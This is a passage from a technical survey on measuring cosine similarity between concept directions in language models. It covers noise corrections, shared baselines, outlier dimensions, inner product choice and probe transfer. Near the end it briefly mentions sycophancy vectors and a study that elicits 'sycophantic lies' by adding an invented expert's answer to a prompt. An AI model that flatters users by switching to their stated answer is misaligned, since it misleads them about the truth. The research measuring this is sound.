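The correction barely changes the cosine of 0.943 between warmth and empathy, because the typical reliability with 1,000 stories per side is about 0.997. With 8 stories per side, the typical reliability is 0.43, and we would expect a cosine of about 0.41 between warmth and empathy and 0.43 between two estimates of warmth alone. These values are so close that it would be practically impossible to tell whether warmth and empathy were the same direction.

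Reliability also matters when the observed similarity is low, because noise can hide a real similarity. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text in a prompt changed language models' accuracy on individual questions, and found that the changes were almost uncorrelated between models. For the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro, the reliability after the Spearman–Brown step was at least 0.75 for all eight models. Noise would therefore have reduced a true correlation by at most a quarter, which is too little to explain the low correlations, so the models really were sensitive on different questions.

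The correction becomes unstable when the reliabilities are low. Suppose both are truly 0.1 and the observed cosine is 0.05, which gives a corrected value of 0.5. If we estimate both reliabilities at 0.02 instead, the result is 2.5, which is impossible for a cosine. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found the same problem with correlations between two measures of how hard training images are to classify. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value for 70 of 100 image classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They also prove that the expected squared error is infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs, because reliability estimates close to zero occur too often.

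Li and Ni recommend correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. With all 50,000 images, where the reliabilities were well estimated, their method raised a correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. If either reliability fails this test, it is better to report the uncorrected cosine with the split-half values and collect more data.

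The Spearman–Brown step works for a single direction wherever the noise lies, because the formula for r depends on the total amount of noise, not on its directions. For scores that compare whole sets of activations, the directions of the noise also matter. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) studies such a score for images that a model knows only through captions. If the captions' noise spreads into directions where the scenes hardly vary, averaging several captions improves the score faster than Spearman–Brown predicts.

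### When a shared baseline raises the cosine

The correction is valid only if the two directions have independent errors, which they don't if both subtract the same baseline. Suppose we compute directions for joy and anger by subtracting the mean of the same n neutral texts from the mean of n joyful texts and the mean of n angry ones. Any error in the neutral mean then appears in both directions. If the model didn't distinguish the three kinds of text, each direction would be pure noise with a squared length of about 2 tr(Σ)/n. Half of that would come from the shared neutral mean, so the expected cosine between the directions would be 0.5.

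A larger baseline sample makes this error smaller. With n texts per concept and m baseline texts, the cosine between two pure-noise directions is n/(n + m), which is 0.09 when m is ten times n. Using separate baseline texts for each concept removes the error.

Split-half tests can have the same problem. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026), a study of how switching off genes changes cells, splits the treated cells into two random halves and compares their average shifts from the same control average. It presents the result only as a check on sampling precision. If the control group were as large as the whole treated group, the expected cosine between the halves would be 1/3 even with no effect, and the Spearman–Brown step would raise it to 0.5. Splitting the control group as well avoids this.

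Measuring two concept directions from the same baseline raises their cosine, even with unlimited data. Suppose the means for joy, anger and neutral text form an equilateral triangle. The directions from neutral to joy and from neutral to anger are then 60° apart, so their cosine is 0.5. More generally, if both concept means are a distance L from the baseline and a distance s from each other, the cosine is 1 − s²/(2L²). For a fixed s, the cosine approaches 1 as the baseline gets farther away.

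Gangloff found this effect in vectors for 136 mathematical concepts. When he subtracted a baseline of texts on subjects such as history and cooking, the average cosine between two concepts was 0.80 to 0.82 in the two models he tested this way, because most of each vector represented "mathematics". With a baseline of general mathematical texts, the average was still 0.68 to 0.79 across four models. Removing the overall mathematics direction as well gave 0.63.

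His solution was centering, which subtracts the average of all the concept means instead of a separate baseline. This removes what the concepts have in common, and it lowered the average cosine to about zero. It also made the vectors better at separating related concepts from unrelated ones. In one model, texts about a mathematical structure scored 98% as high as a parent concept's own texts on the parent's vector. But they also scored 91% as high on the vector of an unrelated structure. After centering, the figures were 76% and −3%.

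An average cosine near zero results from centering, so it isn't evidence about the model. For K equally distant concepts, centering always gives a cosine of −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three concepts and −0.007 for 136. Centering therefore works well only with many concepts, and even then a pair's cosine is meaningful only relative to the average.

Centered vectors also depend on which concepts are in the collection. Scherbakov and colleagues point out that if most of the other emotions are negative, a centered vector for calm will mainly separate good feelings from bad. Their pairs of opposites avoid this because each vector has its own baseline texts. Results from centered vectors are more convincing if they still hold when we leave out part of the collection.

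### How the choice of estimator changes the direction

Different methods can give different directions from the same data, even with unlimited examples. The difference of means, δ, points from one class's average activation to the other's. Fisher's linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹δ, best separates the classes when both have covariance Σ, because it gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons. Logistic regression converges to the same direction if the activations in each class are also normally distributed. Some researchers use the first principal component, the direction along which all the activations vary most, regardless of their labels.

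In a two-dimensional example, let Σ have variances of 9 and 1 and no correlation, and let δ = (3, 1). Dividing each coordinate of δ by its variance gives Σ⁻¹δ = (1/3, 1), which points the same way as (1, 3). Its cosine with δ is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6, so the two directions are 53° apart even without sampling noise. The table compares all three methods for normally distributed activations with two classes of equal size.

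| Method | Direction | Cosine with δ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (3, 1) | 1 | 0.78 |
| Fisher or logistic | (1, 3) | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| First principal component | (13.4, 1) | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The principal component does well here only because the concept moves the activations mostly along the coordinate that varies most. If δ were (0, 1), the principal component would be (1, 0), with a cosine of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its sign is also arbitrary, so two principal components can have a cosine of −0.9 even if they represent the concept the same way.

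The penalty on large weights in logistic regression also affects the probe's direction. When the classes are equal in size, the direction approaches δ under a very strong penalty and can approach Σ⁻¹δ under a weak one. The average cosine of 0.85 between probes and differences of means in *Beyond Fixed Directions* therefore depends partly on how the researchers trained the probes.

Using the same method everywhere does not remove the problem, because Σ can change from one context to another. Suppose that in a second set of texts both variances are 1 and δ is still (3, 1). The Fisher direction is now (3, 1) instead of (1, 3), a rotation of 53°, although the concept moves the activations as before. The difference of means would not have changed. When probes rotate between contexts, it is worth checking whether the difference of means rotates too.

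Fisher's direction is also harder to estimate because it requires inverting Σ. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated covariance has no inverse, so the result depends on how the software handles this. Braun computed Fisher and logistic directions from 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates and measured how well they separated those same activations. The two classes didn't overlap along the Fisher direction, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. Perfect separation is almost always possible with fewer points than dimensions, even if the labels are random, so new examples are needed to show whether the direction represents the concept.

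### Steering vectors that depend on the training seed

Researchers can also train a steering vector, starting from a random vector and adjusting it until adding it to the activations produces the behaviour they want. The result often depends on the random seed, because many different vectors can produce the same behaviour. A difference of means doesn't depend on the seed because it has no random starting point, and neither does logistic regression with a penalty, because it has a single best solution.

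Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained such vectors for Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model had to predict the outputs of a Python function identified only by a codename. Five training runs for the same function, with different seeds, gave vectors with low cosines between them. The learned vectors also had very low cosines with the obvious alternative, the activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its codename. They were no closer to this difference for their own function than to the differences for other functions.

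Wang and colleagues also trained small add-on modules for these tasks. Each module added nearly the same direction at every token they checked, in both related and unrelated texts, with cosines close to 1 in absolute value. These cosines compare directions within a single training run, so we can't tell from them whether another run would produce the same direction.

More training data may not make separate training runs agree if many vectors fit the task equally well. Before concluding that a trained vector differs between two layers, we need several runs at each layer. The cosine between runs at the same layer is the ceiling for the cosine between layers.

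## How do anisotropy and outlier dimensions distort cosine similarity?

Two activations from the same layer of a language model often have a high cosine similarity even if their texts are unrelated. This tendency is called anisotropy, and it is usually measured by the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen tokens. If activations pointed in all directions equally often, this average would be 0. It is higher mainly because activations share an offset, which is often concentrated in one or a few coordinates. Concept directions computed by subtracting one mean activation from another are less affected, because the subtraction removes the shared offset. But a single coordinate can still contribute most of the cosine similarity between two such directions.

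### How similar are unrelated activations?

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy in three early language models. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than two random words are on average. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-word average from that layer's scores.

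Subtracting one number works only if the distortion is the same for every word. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that the distortion varies in BERT, another early model, where cosines understate the similarity of common words. They used pairs of sentences that share a word and compared judgments of whether the word has the same meaning in both. For the most common words, human judges said the meaning was the same in 54% of pairs, but a cosine threshold tuned on the same kind of data classified only 25% of pairs that way.

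Anisotropy also varies between current models. Zeng and colleagues measured it at the middle layers of their three text-and-image models. Random pairs of text activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 in UniAR, 0.51 in Liquid and 0.36 in Emu3.5. In UniAR, the average was 0.65 even when a text activation was paired with an image activation.

They then scaled each activation to length 1 and centered the data by subtracting the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean. In UniAR, the average cosine similarity fell to 0.17 within text and −0.17 between text and images. The remaining 0.17 comes from this choice of center, which leaves the text and image means offset in opposite directions.

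A simple model explains most of this. Suppose each activation is a fixed vector μ plus independent variation with covariance Σ. The dot product of two activations is then about ‖μ‖², and their squared lengths are about ‖μ‖² + tr Σ, so

average cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ)

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports statistics on GPT-2's average activation for each vocabulary item. The typical distance of these averages from their common mean is about 0.8 times that mean's length in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last. With these ratios, the formula gives cosines of 1/(1 + 0.8²) = 0.61 and 1/(1 + 0.3²) = 0.92, close to what Ethayarajh found for individual words.

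Under the same model, averaging activations over the tokens of a text raises the cosine, because averaging shrinks the variation but not μ. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) proves that the cosine between two such averages increases with the length of either text. If single tokens have an average cosine of 0.5, averages over 10 independent tokens have a cosine of about 0.91. Two long texts can therefore look more alike than two short ones even when their content is no more similar.

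The offset can also make a method look more stable than it is. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines whether separate training runs of sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions from activations, find the same directions. In the small model Pythia-160m, the average cosine between the centres of activation clusters was 0.362 before centering and 0.002 after. A method that keeps its directions close to such centres would score well on stability even if it had learned nothing useful.

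### When one coordinate dominates

The offset μ is often concentrated in very few coordinates. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates, of which one always equals 100 and the other 4,095 vary independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two unrelated texts, the dot product is about 100² = 10,000, because the products of the other coordinates largely cancel. Each squared length is about 10,000 + 4,095 = 14,095. The cosine is therefore about 0.71, even though the two activations share only the constant coordinate. If that coordinate equalled 1,000, the cosine would be about 0.996. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves in general that vectors sharing one such coordinate converge in direction as that coordinate grows.

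Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a simple way to detect this. The cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so we can read off what each contributes:

contribution of coordinate i = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In the example, the large coordinate contributes 10,000/14,095, or 0.71, which is the whole cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose representations all have 768 coordinates, and averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for 99.6% of an average cosine of 0.98. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine. They called these coordinates rogue dimensions, which are also commonly called outlier dimensions.

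An outlier dimension that hardly varies adds about the same amount to every cosine and leaves the order of the pairs mostly intact, but one with high variance also determines which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by removing the top coordinate and correlating the new cosines with the old ones. The squared correlation was 0.03 in XLNet's last layer and 0.05 in BERT's layer 11, so almost all of the differences between pairs came from one coordinate.

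These coordinates affect the cosine much more than they affect the model's output. Setting them to zero in the last layer barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet. But in an experiment described in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), holding the three largest coordinates at zero or at their median throughout the network made predictions worse in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-3-8B, though the test used only eight sequences.

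*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains that extreme activation values in the Llama and Qwen models appear at only a few tokens. One or two early layers add these values to the residual stream, where they stay until late layers add values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2-7B, the second of the 32 layers adds them and the 31st cancels them. For these tokens, the cosine similarity between activations at two layers can therefore change abruptly where the extreme values are added or cancelled, for reasons unrelated to any concept.

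The choice of tokens also affects these measurements. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, activations at the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with each other, compared with 0.62 for other positions. Token choice may also explain why *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, while *Transient Reserves* finds values in the thousands at the opening token. Zeng and colleagues excluded the first token of each sentence when they measured anisotropy.

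### When does cosine fail?

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models to test when another measure works better than cosine. The study scored each measure by how well it agreed with labels for similarity, paraphrase or entailment in seven datasets. One alternative replaces each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector and then correlates the ranks, so the largest value gets only the top rank, however large it is.

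In nine of the 19 models, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. In those nine, the rank measure's correlation with the labels was on average 0.053 higher than cosine's, a useful gain given that cosine's correlation averaged only 0.32. In the other ten, even the best alternative to cosine gained only 0.001. The gain tended to be larger in models with a greater share of variance in their largest coordinate (rank correlation 0.86). GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

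Most of the models in the second group had been trained to produce vectors for comparison by cosine. Those in the first group were mostly ordinary language models, the kind in which researchers look for concept directions. But these results are about comparing texts, and they don't measure how badly an outlier distorts the cosine between two concept directions.

### Why concept directions are affected differently

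A constant offset has no effect on a difference of means, because both class means contain it. In the example with one coordinate fixed at 100, that coordinate of δ is 0. A probe's offset b also absorbs a constant. Anisotropy of 0.75 between activations therefore doesn't imply a high cosine between difference-of-means directions. But if someone uses the mean activation on texts about a concept as the direction, without subtracting anything, any two such vectors will have a high cosine.

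An outlier with high variance doesn't cancel out of δ. Suppose the large coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 instead of being constant. The total variance is then 4,095 + 50² = 6,595. With 100 texts per class, the noise in δ has an average squared length of 2 × 6,595/100, or about 132. The outlier contributes 50 of this, or 38%. Using more texts reduces the noise but leaves the outlier's share at 38%.

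This makes cosines both lower and less predictable. If the true δ has a squared length of 82 and lies in the other coordinates, the expected cosine between two estimates of it falls from about 0.50 without the outlier to about 0.38 with it. For two directions that are pure noise, the standard deviation of the cosine rises from 0.016 to about 0.27. (With an effective dimension of only 7, the 1/√D formula overestimates it at 0.38.)

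An outlier dimension can also have a different mean in each class, and then even unlimited data won't remove its effect on the direction. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found an example in Google's Gemma 3 models. They computed a difference-of-means direction for negation in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, using 150 sentence pairs per language that differed only in negation. In Gemma-3-4B, the average cosine between languages was 0.96, which suggests a nearly identical direction. But one coordinate held 86% to 93% of each direction's squared length. Without that coordinate, the average cosine was 0.64, so the typical angle was about 50° rather than 16°.

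We can calculate the effect of one coordinate exactly. Let p and q be the shares of the squared lengths of u and v that it holds, and let c be the cosine between the vectors without it. If the coordinate has the same sign in both vectors, then

cos(u, v) = √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) × c

With p = q = 0.89 and c = 0.64, the result is 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.64 = 0.96, as in Gemma-3-4B. If the signs differ, the first term is negative.

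An outlier can also lower a cosine when its share differs between the two directions. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, the outlier's share ranged from 0.2% in one language to 53% in another. If two directions have those shares and a cosine of 0.64 in the other coordinates, the formula gives a full cosine of at most 0.47. Across all pairs of languages, removing the outlier raised the average cosine from 0.54 to 0.64. In the two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the largest coordinate changed the average by no more than 0.002.

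The outlier was also unnecessary for steering. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it from the Gemma directions and scaled the directions back to their original length, the success rate for adding or removing negation in translations changed by less than one percentage point on average. In the two larger models, the rescaling made the remaining coordinates about three times as strong, so the test didn't measure how well they would work at their original strength.

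A model with large outliers doesn't necessarily have them in every concept direction. Reblitz-Richardson found that one coordinate held 32% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B, but no coordinate held more than 1.9% of the squared length of its negation directions. Nguyen and colleagues read activations from both sentences of each pair at matching words, which probably cancelled most of the outlier. This is a reason to check the directions as well as the model.

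### Remedies and what they can destroy

**Centering** removes a constant offset from activations but doesn't change their variances. Subtracting the same vector from both classes doesn't change the difference between their means. Centering the concept vectors themselves is a different operation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centering activations brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions also have high variance.

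Centering can also improve an overall score while making the relevant comparisons worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examines how faithfully distances between activations reflect differences between demographic groups. Centering raised the correlation over all pairs from 0.19 to 0.30, but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested, in one case from 0.46 to 0.38. The overall correlation rose because centering put the three types on a common scale. The choice of mean also matters. If Zeng and colleagues had subtracted the text mean from text and the image mean from images, they would have removed the gap they wanted to study.

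**Standardising** also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so a coordinate with high variance no longer dominates. It was the most successful remedy in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, improving agreement with human judgements nearly everywhere except in BERT's early layers. It also made similarity scores from the late layers, which had looked poor, about as good as those from the middle layers.

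Two directions need to be divided by the same standard deviations, because different scaling can change the angle between them. Suppose δ = (1, 1) in two contexts. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in both, but the second has a standard deviation of 1 in the first context and 5 in the second. Standardising each context separately gives (1, 1) and (1, 0.2), which are 34° apart. When comparing base models with their successors, Tsatsos avoided this by dividing both sets of activations by the base model's standard deviations.

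If we divide each activation coordinate by its standard deviation, we have to multiply the matching probe weight by that standard deviation to keep the probe's scores the same. Standardising can magnify noise in coordinates that barely vary. It also ignores correlations between coordinates, which full whitening takes into account.

**Removing the top principal components** subtracts the directions along which activations vary most, even if those directions don't line up with single coordinates. In the nine models with a dominant coordinate, Parupudi found that removing ten components raised cosine's average correlation with the labels from 0.32 to 0.42. In the other ten models, removing them lowered the correlation by 0.014 because the top components carried useful information. Removing ten random directions had little effect on the rank measure's advantage, so the improvement depended on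 which directions were removed.

This remedy can remove almost all of a concept direction. The sycophancy vector that Luo and colleagues built for Qwen3-14B lay almost entirely within the eight dimensions of greatest variance, so removing ten components would leave almost none of it. The number of components removed also matters. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, but in RoBERTa's last layer, removing only the first would have worked better.

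**Dropping coordinates** is the most transparent remedy, because readers can see what was removed. It works well if one coordinate dominates, as in Gemma, but it discards any information about the concept in that coordinate. We should choose the coordinates by a rule fixed in advance and drop the same ones from both vectors. Otherwise we could easily keep dropping coordinates until the cosine supports the conclusion we prefer.

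### A check for any reported cosine

Before interpreting a cosine between two directions, we can test how much it depends on a few coordinates:

1. Compute each coordinate's contribution and sort the contributions by absolute size.
2. Remove the top one, three and five coordinates from both vectors.
3. Recompute the cosine each time, using the new lengths.

If two directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of 0.5 spread evenly over roughly normal coordinates, removing the top five coordinates changes the cosine by less than 0.01. A much larger change, as in Gemma-3-4B, means the cosine depends on a few coordinates.

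A large outlier in only one of the two vectors adds little to the dot product but makes that vector longer, which lowers the cosine. If we look only at each coordinate's contribution to the dot product, we can miss this outlier, so we should also check how much of each vector's squared length comes from its largest coordinates.

If removing the outlier coordinates changes the cosine a lot, the chance baseline and the split-half cosine need to be recomputed without them, since an outlier can distort those too. I would report the cosine with and without these coordinates. In Gemma-3-4B, the cosine of 0.64 without the outlier still supports the claim that the direction is substantially similar between languages, but not that it is nearly identical.

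## Which inner product should the angle be measured in, and which one predicts probe transfer?

The cosine between two vectors depends on the scale of the axes. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but stretching the first axis threefold turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8 and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine is 0.8.

An inner product turns two vectors into a number and defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one example. Others have the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The cosine of the angle between u and v is then uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu · vᵀMv). Choosing M means choosing how to scale the axes before measuring the angle.

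*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) lists which changes of coordinates leave each common measure unchanged. Rotations and uniform rescaling do not change plain cosines, principal angles or CKA, but stretching a single axis can. A plain cosine therefore describes the model only if something about the model fixes the relative scales of the axes.

### Does training fix the scale of the axes?

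Training can leave these scales undetermined, as *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows for recommender systems. These models give every user and every item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user has (2, 1). The predicted scores are 3 and 1. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, the scores stay the same, but the cosine between the two items rises from 0 to 0.8.

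The penalty for large weights determines whether training singles out one of these versions. If the penalty applies to the product of the two weight matrices, all the rescaled versions have the same loss, so the cosines are arbitrary. If the model has as many dimensions as items, one rescaling even makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. But Steck and colleagues point out that a unique scale isn't necessarily the one that best reflects similarity in meaning.

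Transformers have the same freedom in some places. In attention, the model computes a query vector at one position and a key vector at another, and their dot product determines how much the first position reads from the second. Yao and colleagues note that we can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose without changing the output. The cosines between keys can change, though. Some software saves memory by discarding stored keys that have a high cosine with other keys, so it could discard different tokens in two models with identical outputs. The rotary position encoding in many current models restricts which matrices are allowed but doesn't remove the problem.

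In the residual stream, normalisation removes most of this freedom. Before a layer reads the stream, many current models divide the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Dividing the activations (2, 0) and (2, 2) by their root mean squares gives (1.41, 0) and (1, 1). If we first stretch the first axis threefold, we get (1.41, 0) and (1.34, 0.45). To undo the stretch, the next layer would have to keep the first coordinate unchanged for one activation and multiply it by 0.75 for the other, which no fixed weights can do. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, so the weights can compensate for it. Under this type of normalisation, the linear changes to the stream that preserve the model's function also preserve cosines.

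The freedom returns after the last normalisation. Doubling one gain there and halving the matching coordinate of every output-token vector leaves the model's output unchanged, provided the model doesn't also use those vectors as input embeddings. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao et al., 2026) argues that this freedom extends to every hidden layer because the residual stream is a sum of layer outputs. The example above suggests that this fails when the layers normalise their inputs.

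A fixed scale may also not be a relevant one, because a layer can have a very small gain for an outlier dimension. A coordinate that dominates the cosine may then have little influence on what the layer computes. Still, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* gives a reason why plain angles often seem meaningful even though the training objective doesn't require it. Gradient descent tends towards solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular.

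### Why activation differences and probe weights need opposite weightings

If we triple the first coordinate of every activation, the first coordinate of a difference of means also triples, but we must divide a probe's first weight by 3 to keep its scores the same. In general, when each activation x becomes Ax, a difference of means δ becomes Aδ and a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A.

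The same stretch can therefore raise the cosine between two differences of means and lower the cosine between two probe weight vectors. If (1, 1) and (1, −1) are differences of means, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. If they are probe weights, they become (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), and their cosine falls from 0 to −0.8.

Weighting by the covariance Σ of the activations gives angles that don't depend on the scale of the axes. The right weighting is M = Σ⁻¹ for differences of means and M = Σ for probe weights. Suppose the two coordinates were uncorrelated and each had a variance of 1 before the stretch, so their variances are now 9 and 1. Both pairs are then perpendicular again, because the weighted product is (3 × 3)/9 − 1 = 0 for the two differences and 9 × (1/3 × 1/3) − 1 = 0 for the two probes.

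Whitening achieves the same thing by transforming the data. It multiplies the activations by Σ^(−1/2), so that their variance is 1 in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. In a small experiment on images of digits, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports that variances along the principal axes ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were almost exactly 1 afterwards.

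Weighting by Σ⁻¹ magnifies directions in which the activations hardly vary, and it is as hard to estimate as Fisher's discriminant. Weighting by Σ shrinks those directions and requires no inverse, so the weighted cosine between probes is much easier to estimate.

Researchers also often compute the cosine between a probe and a steering vector, although the two transform differently. Yao and colleagues argue that this comparison needs an explicit choice of inner product. The earlier example of Fisher's discriminant shows why. With variances of 9 and 1, the difference of means was (3, 1), Fisher's direction was (1/3, 1), and the angle between them was 53°. Multiplying Fisher's direction by Σ gives (3, 1), which is the difference of means. The 53° angle therefore came from comparing two types of vector, and we can't use it to tell whether the methods found different concepts.

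The usual penalty on large probe weights also makes the probe depend on how each axis is scaled. Stretching an axis lets the probe get the same output with a smaller weight on it, which lowers the penalty. So a probe trained after the stretch will generally differ from the old probe with its weights rescaled to match.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed choosing the inner product based on what a right angle should mean. Their theory covers the last step of a language model, where the model takes the dot product of its final activation λ with each token's output vector γ. The probability of a token is proportional to e^(λ·γ). A concept direction here is the average of differences between output vectors, such as the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king".

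Multiplying all output vectors by an invertible matrix and all final activations by its inverse transpose leaves every probability unchanged. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine an inner product. Park and colleagues therefore add a requirement based on meaning. They define two concepts as causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because all four combinations exist: king, queen, roi and reine. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes every pair of separable concepts perpendicular.

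To find one, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, learning that a randomly chosen word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows the options to a family of inner products with d free numbers, which set the scales of d separable concepts. Setting them all to 1 gives

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. This is the ordinary dot product after whitening the output vectors. The paper acknowledges that it has no principle for setting the free numbers to 1.

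If the assumptions hold, the inner product also turns a direction for reading a concept into one for changing it. Let u be the output direction for gender and v the one for capitalisation. Adding Cov(γ)⁻¹u to the final activation changes the log odds of "King" over "king" in proportion to uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v, which is zero because the concepts are separable. The same addition raises the log odds of "queen" over "king", because uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹u is positive.

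Park and colleagues tested this on Llama 2-7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and translations. For 26 concepts, the difference between two paired words matched the direction estimated from the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and the larger overlaps were mainly between related concepts, such as different verb forms. Adding the gender vector had the predicted effect on "queen" and "King".

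However, near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence for the theory. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same whitening gives similar results for meaningless categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". Words for joy were also nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although we would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Even a random, untrained matrix of output vectors gave the same pattern. Whitening pushes the token vectors towards right angles with each other, and in thousands of dimensions most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

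The pairs that are not perpendicular are more informative. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, measured 28 contrasts between eight European languages in three models. Most contrasts without a language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions tended to follow linguistic similarity. Contrasts that share a language, such as English–French and English–German, would overlap anyway because they have a shared baseline. But the Italian–Portuguese direction partly separated French texts from Spanish ones, even though those two contrasts have no language in common.

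Whitening can also help in practice, though this doesn't prove the theory. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on the output vectors of Gemma 2-2B learned meaningful features only after whitening.

The main limitation for our purposes is that the theory covers only the output. Park and colleagues say they don't address intermediate layers, where researchers find most concept directions. The theory also requires concepts that pairs of single tokens can express, which excludes truthfulness and sycophancy. Even "princess" can't be used in a pair for Llama 2, because it is two tokens.

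Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, extend the idea to activation differences from intermediate layers. Because activations transform in the opposite way to output vectors, Nguyen and Leng weight by Cov(γ) rather than its inverse. This assumes that the output geometry also applies in intermediate layers, which the original theory doesn't show. Hu and colleagues instead define an inner product on the hidden layers themselves, under which the basic units they are looking for are nearly perpendicular. Since the near-right angles come from the definition, they aren't evidence that the units are unrelated.

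A fixed inner product may not be appropriate even at the output. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue for information geometry, which measures a change in the activation by how much it changes the predicted probabilities. For small changes, the inner product is given by the covariance of the output vectors under the model's current prediction, so the angle between two directions depends on the text the model is reading.

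### Measuring transfer: wrong direction or wrong threshold?

For probes, a more practical way to choose an inner product is to check which cosine predicts whether a probe will work on new data. The simplest measure of how well it works is transfer accuracy, the share of correct answers when we train a probe on dataset A and apply it unchanged to dataset B.

Low transfer accuracy can mean that the probe has the wrong direction for B, or only the wrong threshold. Suppose a truth probe trained on A labels a statement true if its score is above 0. On B, two true statements score 6 and 5, and two false ones score 3 and 2. The probe labels all four true, so its accuracy is 50%, but any threshold between 3 and 5 would give 100%. This happens when the average activation differs between A and B along the probe's direction, for example because the texts in B are longer.

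AUROC avoids this problem because it only compares positive and negative examples from B with each other. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order, so the AUROC here is 1. If the false statements scored higher than the true ones, the AUROC would be 0, and changing the threshold couldn't fix that.

AUROC is unaffected by a shift in scores only if the shift is the same for all of B. Suppose B also contains four longer statements, with scores exactly 10 higher than those of the first four. The long false statements now score higher than the short true ones, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75, even though the direction still separates true from false perfectly at each length.

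Ying and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well their truthfulness probes detected sycophantic lies. To collect these lies, they asked the model science questions twice, the second time adding an invented biography of an expert user who had already chosen an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie.

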